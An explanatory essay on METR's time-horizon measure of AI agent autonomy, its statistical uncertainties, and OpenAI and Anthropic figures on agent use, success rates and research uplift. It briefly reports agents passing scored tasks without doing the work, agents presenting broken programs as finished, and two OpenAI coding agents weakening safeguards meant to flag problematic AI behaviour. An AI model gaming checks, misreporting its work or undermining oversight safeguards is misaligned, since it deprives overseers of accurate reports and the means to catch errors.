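METR gives AI agents tasks that software can score, and nobody corrects the agents while they work. The results therefore include the failures that a supervisor would normally fix. METR uses these results to estimate each agent's time horizon.

### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

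METR first pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while it times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as four hours long. If METR has no successful attempts, its researchers estimate the length.

Each AI agent then attempts each task several times (about eight in the first study, six now), usually with the same instructions and tools the people had. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents sometimes find ways to pass without doing the work, so METR also searches for suspicious attempts and has staff review them.

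Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It assumes that an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the task is exactly h long, t/h is 1 and the probability is one half. Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which determines the rest of the curve:

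| Task length | GPT-5's chance of success on METR's curve |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The half-life and Weibull models are other curves that researchers have fitted to the same kind of data.

### What a horizon means

A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, so an agent with that horizon doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

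METR's tasks are single pieces of work that nobody could easily split up, so a 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent could hold a job for 27 hours. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task. A better example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another problem.

An agent's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing the horizon doesn't help anyone recognise in advance which tasks GPT-5 will complete every time.

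The human times come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a small set of changes to METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'. If that ratio applied generally, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an experienced team member about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

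### From two seconds to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. They projected that, if the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

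In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The agents hadn't changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for some older ones and raised them for newer ones. The estimated horizon of a GPT-4 version from 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Zhao points out that the two sets share 155 tasks, so their results support each other less than they appear to.

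METR's published figures for three models show how much the time horizon depends on the required success rate. METR measured the first two models on the original tasks and the third on the newer set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour |

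*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, the 50% horizon would reach a working month around September 2027, compared with around June 2028 at the original doubling time of seven months. If the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, it would reach a working month around May 2028 even at the faster pace.

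The new figures are lower than the old ones would predict. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the best models to about 68 hours by November, not 27. The new tasks may be harder for their length, or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The same growth from the bottom of that range would lead to about 30 hours.

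Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the year's software forecasts already looked much too conservative. The November figure was close to the January prediction, though it was measured on different tasks.

### How firm the estimates are

METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions describes an experiment with the results for Opus 4.6, which had occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. Although this made the agent's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

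This happens because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures there make the curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

Failing easy tasks would be alarming in an unsupervised worker, but here it raised the 50% horizon, the best-known measure of autonomy, by a third. With those failures included, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon; without them, it would have been about a quarter. The growing gap in the table above may therefore come more from the fitted curve than from newer agents becoming less dependable on medium-length tasks.

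Fitting other reasonable curves changes Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more, often shifting the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For example, when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks that the model had done very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

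The human times are also rough. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR relies on such estimates for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set. Because the times are noisy, the longest ones are also more likely to be overestimates. METR's tentative correction for this noise lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

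Errors in the human times affect the growth rate much less than the horizons themselves. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the trend would keep its slope. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people, however, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

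A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November pace. That is less than the nine months between the two dates given above for a one-month horizon, so a forecaster has more to gain from learning how fast horizons will grow than from learning exactly how long they are now.

The growth rate could still be wrong for other reasons. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, those tasks would seem shorter than they are compared with the easy ones, and recent progress would probably seem slower than it was. The January update also showed that a new set of tasks can change the doubling time by a fifth.

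Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's. The change mainly affected estimates for older models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a general scale, without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these estimates, the results were almost identical to METR's original chart. So the chart may be a good record of how quickly AI has improved at these tasks, even where minutes and hours are a misleading unit.

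Extending the chart to tasks that take months is riskier. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer ones may not follow the same pattern. A 100-hour task might be barely harder for an AI than a 30-hour one, or much harder.

Measuring longer time horizons will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR already warns on its main page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the January tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the tasks were too easy to show the limit of what the model could do.

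### When the people fail too

METR's method may also underestimate AI's abilities. In the first study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR used only those successes to set the tasks' lengths.

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish it in four hours, and the other two give up after eight. METR would call it a four-hour task. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts would match the people's success rate, but its horizon would be only about four hours. The four people spent 24 hours in total and succeeded twice, or once for every 12 hours of work. By that measure, the agent has matched people on a 12-hour task.

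ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If both corrections are right, this increase would roughly cancel METR's tentative 30% reduction for noisy task lengths.

People's own 50% horizon on this measure is only about an hour and a half, but professional programmers don't fail at half of the work that takes them longer than a morning. The people in METR's tests had no history with the project and, unlike employees, could not ask a colleague for help or come back to the problem the next week. A model with a 27-hour horizon may therefore not be as far ahead of professionals as it seems, though Kinniment and colleagues found that the best models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

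The argument is good for judging whether an agent could replace a contractor who works under the same conditions. It's less relevant to whether anyone can stop checking the agent's work, because a 50% failure rate leaves half the results wrong, no matter how often people would also have failed. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A contractor who gives up after eight hours and admits it has wasted a day, but an agent that delivers a broken program as if it were finished may cause more trouble later.

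### Other fields and messier work

Most of METR's tasks come from software, where AI is particularly strong. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. For instance, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and would lag by about 19 to 24 months if both doubled every 3.6 months.

The growth rates may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, including METR's horizon, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so AI companies can train models on many problems. Epoch AI cautions that fields without such checks may not have seen the same acceleration.

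*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a separate machine-learning benchmark, using language models' estimates of how long each result would take a person rather than measured times. Adjusting these to match the author's own estimates for three tasks made the horizons three to eight times shorter and gave a doubling time of 5.7 months. As with METR's data, the length of the horizons depends heavily on whose estimates of human time are used.

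In some fields, a time horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own attempt to measure video understanding, in which the time a task took humans poorly predicted whether the AI succeeded. If an agent is about as likely to fail a two-minute task as a two-hour one, no task length marks the limit of its ability.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria for success. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that agents lag on messy work but are still getting better at it, at least within the range METR tested.

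Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and noticed that agents had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. The kinds of failure also differed between models. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of 31 failed runs, while OpenAI's later o1 model did so in only 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with 8 for GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder.

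Passing an automatic test can also be a low standard. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when it assesses the whole piece of work instead of running a scoring program. This may be one reason Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did so well on technical benchmarks but, as Hong reported, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside AI companies are dozens of times shorter than projections from METR's data.

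### Tests of judgment

In its November report, METR also tried to measure work that software can't easily score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two tests of such work.

In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own staff's job. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Newer models did better, though: METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR.

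In the other test, models judged the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of arguments with human ratings that METR (2026) had also included in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. Judging an argument takes far less time than writing a large program, so task length doesn't easily explain the result.

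Earlier tests had also shown poor judgment. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. If nobody corrects such a choice early, an agent can spend days on the wrong problem, even if it does the work very well.

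These results are weak evidence about the pace of improvement. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Such tasks need expert judges, who may disagree or change their standards as models improve. Forecasters have a growth rate for coding horizons but no comparable one for judgment, and it would be a mistake to apply the coding rate to judgment just because it is the only one available.

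### What horizons add to uplift

A time horizon is more direct evidence about autonomy than uplift is, mainly because nobody fixes the agent's mistakes. Suppose the office's reports were as self-contained as METR's tasks and took a person one hour each. An agent on GPT-5's curve would then write about 34 bad drafts in every 100, a rate that nobody could work out from the editor's uplift.

METR also gives every model broadly the same tasks, whereas office workers choose what to delegate. A better model should therefore score higher on METR's tasks. Scores become harder to compare whenever METR changes the tasks, but it can then run some of the old models on the new ones, as it did in January. An office can't easily redo last year's work with this year's AI and staff who are as inexperienced as they were then.

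A time horizon doesn't measure failures much rarer than one in five, which matter most for work that nobody checks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If scoring mistakes made two of 228 equally weighted tasks impossible to pass, those two alone would create a failure rate of almost 1%.

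METR's score also doesn't measure how much harm a failure causes. An agent that leaves a program unfinished and one that deletes the customer's data both fail the task. Nor does the score show whether the agent knew that something was wrong, which matters because an office could safely use a much weaker agent that reliably asked for help at the right moments.

METR does not treat strong results on verifiable tasks as enough to establish autonomy. To assess Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used its own tests, a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

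## What AI laboratories report about their own research

Productivity studies and time-horizon measurements usually involve different people doing different work, so it is hard to tell from them whether assistance and autonomy improve together. AI laboratories offer better evidence because their researchers use the newest models all day, and OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents finish the work without help.

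### Agent use and success at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of coding agents in dollars, at the prices it charges customers. Willison describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher used about $50 worth a day in April 2026 and $600 worth in late August. EconoTimes reports that the median was $2,400 by October.

OpenAI also adds up the time its agents spend running, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an October figure of 5.7 per researcher, an elevenfold increase.

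| At OpenAI | Earlier | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median daily agent use per researcher | about $50 (April) | $2,400 | 48 times |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | about 0.5 | 5.7 | 11 times |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks finished without intervention | 23% (March) | 46% | 2 times |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks finished without intervention | 13% (March) | 35% | 2.7 times |

Use grew much faster than the success rate, though the comparison is a little unfair because a rate that starts at 23% can't rise more than about fourfold.

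Suppose a team gave its agents 10 two-to-four-hour tasks a week in March and 110 a week in October, in line with the growth in running time. The agents would finish about 2 tasks a week unaided in March and 51 in October. But the number of tasks that failed or needed a person's help would also rise, from about 8 a week to 59, so the team would have more to supervise even though it was getting far more done.

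In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters because a month later the agents were still finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves.

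Spending and running time don't measure uplift either. An agent that runs all night without producing anything useful adds as much to both as one that solves the problem. OpenAI cautions that spending can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or because the agents behave differently.

Some of the growth comes from people getting into the habit of using agents. OpenAI found that the amount of text agents produced for the median user rose 56-fold in its research department, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. It seems unlikely that the amount of work the legal department completed also rose 13-fold.

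A survey of 101 people at OpenAI is better evidence of uplift. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. That is in the same range as the change in value that METR's survey of technical workers found, and far below the growth in use. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that an elevenfold rise in running time might correspond to a much smaller rise in output.

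### How OpenAI judges success

For the September report, an AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. If, for example, the agent classified 46 tasks as successes, 54 as failures and another 25 as uncertain, the success rate without the uncertain tasks would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October.

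The time bands are also estimates. Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how many hours of human work went into each of a large number of pull requests. The models ranked the pull requests in a very similar order, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If OpenAI's estimates are equally uncertain, many of its two-to-four-hour tasks could belong in the next band up or down. This would affect the trend less than the levels, as with METR's horizons.

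When an agent finishes a task "without human intervention", a researcher still chose the task, wrote the instructions and could reject the result. An intervention also doesn't always mean that the agent would have failed, because a researcher may step in to save time or after a change of mind. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the 25% success rate on code for serving models as a 75% failure rate. But agents presumably completed some of the tasks in that 75% after a hint or two, and those would count as successes in a study of supervised work.

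The biggest difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing serving code, so a change in the mix of tasks could raise the overall success rate even if the agents never improved. For example, if researchers had delegated only serving code in March, but 39% monitoring and 61% serving code in October, the overall rate would have risen from 25% to 46%. That is almost exactly the improvement OpenAI reported.

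This is an extreme case, but monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers also began to hand over longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to hide improvement. The time bands correct for the extra length but not for other kinds of difficulty. Models also got much better at METR's tasks over the same months, so delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise. OpenAI could test how much it explains by running October's agents on a sample of the tasks from March.

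The success rates also don't measure harm. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent can do that and still complete its assigned task.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The writer Ramez Naam argues, based on figures like OpenAI's, that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He converts each company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into the time horizon that METR would be expected to find. He then compares that time horizon with how the company's AI did on the work of the company's own staff.

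Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, whose figures come from the document it published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Both ratios are above 110 if he uses the horizons in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project. If he uses his estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, the ratios are 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

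Twelve minutes seems very short for agents that finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, but METR's curve leads to a similar figure. Suppose OpenAI's two bands represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each. Only one curve of METR's type passes through both success rates for a given month:

| Implied horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
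| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed. This fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied.

The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because they are extrapolated from much longer tasks. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be less than 10 minutes. The same changes move the 50% horizon by only a few minutes, so the growth at 50% is better evidence for a forecast than the apparent standstill at 80%.

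Naam considers three objections to his argument: that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The objection about the index somewhat weakens his largest ratios. If the best public models' 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 27 hours METR found at 50%, it is around five and a half hours, not 26.7. OpenAI's 12 minutes is then about 27 times shorter, rather than 133. The objection applies less to the comparison that uses each company's own model, because its ratio of 33 implies a converted horizon of 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model, close to METR's result.

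If Anthropic were far ahead, its model could account for much of the gap between OpenAI's staff and the best model anywhere, but not for the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's work with OpenAI's own model. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released equally detailed data and argues that it should. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether its agents would do better on this measure.

Researchers sometimes delegate impossible tasks, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist, and these could substantially distort the results. If 15% of delegated tasks of every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 5.7. If more than 20% were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however good it was.

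METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's bands reflect how long its own researchers would take on familiar code, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would be 11 to 40 hours by METR's measure, a range that easily includes METR's 27 hours. At 80% success, OpenAI's 12 minutes would become 1 to 3.6 hours, which is still shorter than METR's five and a half hours, but not dozens of times shorter.

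Naam's ratios therefore probably exaggerate the error in METR's chart. Even so, on the tasks that researchers at OpenAI actually delegate, agents could be expected to succeed unaided four times out of five only if the tasks were very short.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In the next quarter, the amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to an October securities filing cited in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), from the news site Infobae.

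These two figures are hard to reconcile. If an engineer contributes 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 90% of it, the remaining 10% is still four and a half times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more by hand while also supervising Claude. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for engineers to be typing only as much as they did in 2024. It may be that high, since the figure in the filing was "over 90%", or the two figures may be based on different ways of counting code. Either way, they are too uncertain to support precise estimates.

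Both measure assistance. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's code instead of writing it line by line, so a person has usually been involved in producing the code that Anthropic counts. The share that Claude wrote doesn't show how many of its attempts engineers threw away, or how much they corrected before accepting the rest. The editor's office could truthfully say that AI wrote 70% of its reports. If the editor repaired the three bad drafts instead of starting again, the office might say 95%, even though the AI would be no better at working alone.

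Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is closer to a measure of autonomy. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they take, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

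An agent that can do all this needs far less help than one that waits for instructions at every step, but the engineer could still refuse to deploy the repair. The 26% measures how much of the work people hand over in large pieces, which is evidence of their trust as well as Claude's ability, but it doesn't show how often engineers refuse.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But even if Claude led 100% of the work by Anthropic's definition, people could still be supervising all of it, so a trend that reaches 100% would not by itself establish full automation.

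### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these figures come from the companies themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to find out how AI assistance affects a laboratory's results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

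METR measured Anthropic's progress by the capability of its models rather than by the amount of code it produced. It used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR considers a doubling most likely but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks because benchmarks contain few tasks of any other kind.

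The cause is harder to establish because there is no Anthropic without AI to compare against. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR believes factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI assistance alone would bring Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old rate.

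Readers have to take some of this on trust because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The hidden material might therefore strengthen the case for acceleration, but METR does not describe it as proof.

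### How much faster the researchers work

A laboratory's progress does not speed up by the same factor as its researchers' work. Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, uses a simple economic model to infer the speedup in researchers' work from the speedup in progress.

A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently that power is used. AI assistance mainly helps researchers find more efficient methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, efficiency must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

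Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI doesn't supply. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress on efficiency grows only with the square root of labour. Finding better methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at an uplift of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

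The estimated labour uplift depends heavily on how much Anthropic's overall progress has sped up. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, then by the same reasoning efficiency must improve about 1.5 times as fast, which takes a little over twice as much labour. If progress is 3 times as fast, it takes 16 to 25 times as much labour. Across METR's range of plausible speeds, the uplift could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to more than 16, even before the adjustment for harder ideas.

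The survey at OpenAI implied an uplift of about 1.7. Anthropic's and OpenAI's questions probably measured different things. People might say that AI lets them finish their tasks twelve times as fast and still be unwilling to give up half of their colleagues. Anthropic may be ahead, but a sevenfold difference in how much staff at two leading laboratories gain from similar tools would be surprising.

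In Cotra's model, an uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, not that Claude could do the research alone.

Anthropic nevertheless uses the pace of progress as a warning sign. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which Cotra describes as capabilities improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, for reasons plausibly connected to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. This is a reasonable use of an uplift measure, because faster progress can be dangerous whether or not people still supervise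 the AI.

### One jump or a faster pace

A single unusually good model could also account for much of the acceleration METR measured. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could support this reading, in which Anthropic's scores would have jumped with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept rising at the old rate.

Suppose a laboratory's score normally rises 10 points a year, but one year it rises 19, or 1.9 times the old rate. If a single breakthrough added the extra 9 points, the laboratory should expect a rise of about 10 the next year. If researchers are instead working faster, it should expect at least 19. The rise could also combine a 6-point jump from a breakthrough with an underlying rise of 13, which is only 1.3 times the old rate, the bottom of METR's range.

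Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump with no lasting acceleration. Adding these more recent models to the chart raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. After a single jump, later models should have pulled the average back towards the old rate.

That is a good argument against a jump followed by normal progress. It is weaker against a jump followed by a modest acceleration, because too few models have appeared since Mythos to estimate a growth rate very precisely. Another year of scores would help a great deal. For now, it is reasonable to believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI is a large part of the reason, but the underlying pace could easily be closer to 1.3 times than 2.

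### Whether assistance and autonomy rose together

At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on agents doubled about once a month between April and October, while the implied 50% horizon on delegated tasks doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon seems to have barely moved, though it is hard to estimate. Running time doubled about three and a half times, compared with 1.4 times for the 50% horizon.

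Agents got better at working alone as their use grew, but someone who saw only the growth in use would probably have greatly overestimated the improvement. Even after improving, agents failed at or needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

There is much less data on uplift itself. OpenAI's survey covers a single point in time, so it gives no growth rate. Anthropic's code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, but engineers clearly did not become five times as productive in that time. The share of work that Claude led grew proportionally even faster, mainly because it started near zero. Anthropic has not published an unassisted success rate to compare with either figure.

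Two laboratories over a few months are also a small sample. Model quality, available computing power, staff experience with agents and other factors were all rising at the same time, so we cannot work out from these figures how much autonomy to expect from a given amount of uplift, or whether the relationship will stay the same.

The researchers describe a division of labour that the averages don't show. OpenAI's agents did more of every kind of work between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra came from people.

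This may be changing. The same interviewees said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. If researchers lose it, uplift might rise only a little at first, because people would still need to check whether the agents' ideas were good.

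## Why rare events decide whether a car can drive alone

Engineers were trying to automate driving long before AI laboratories tried to automate their own research. In about 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early car from Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He later led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* he says the work is nowhere near done.

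A perfect ride is weak evidence that a car can drive alone, because most rides are uneventful whoever is driving. *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), puts the rate of reported crashes in the United States at 190 per 100 million miles, or about one every 530,000 miles. A car could crash a hundred times as often and still complete 99.8% of ten-mile trips without crashing.

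With driver assistance, an attentive human driver can deal with the rare moments when the system fails. A driverless car has nobody inside who can do this, so safety depends on how the car handles those moments.

### The long tail

The *long tail* consists of many kinds of rare situations that together make up a large share of the hard cases. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares learning to drive from data to studying a million lottery tickets, which would probably include no jackpot, even though the jackpot is the most important thing about the lottery.

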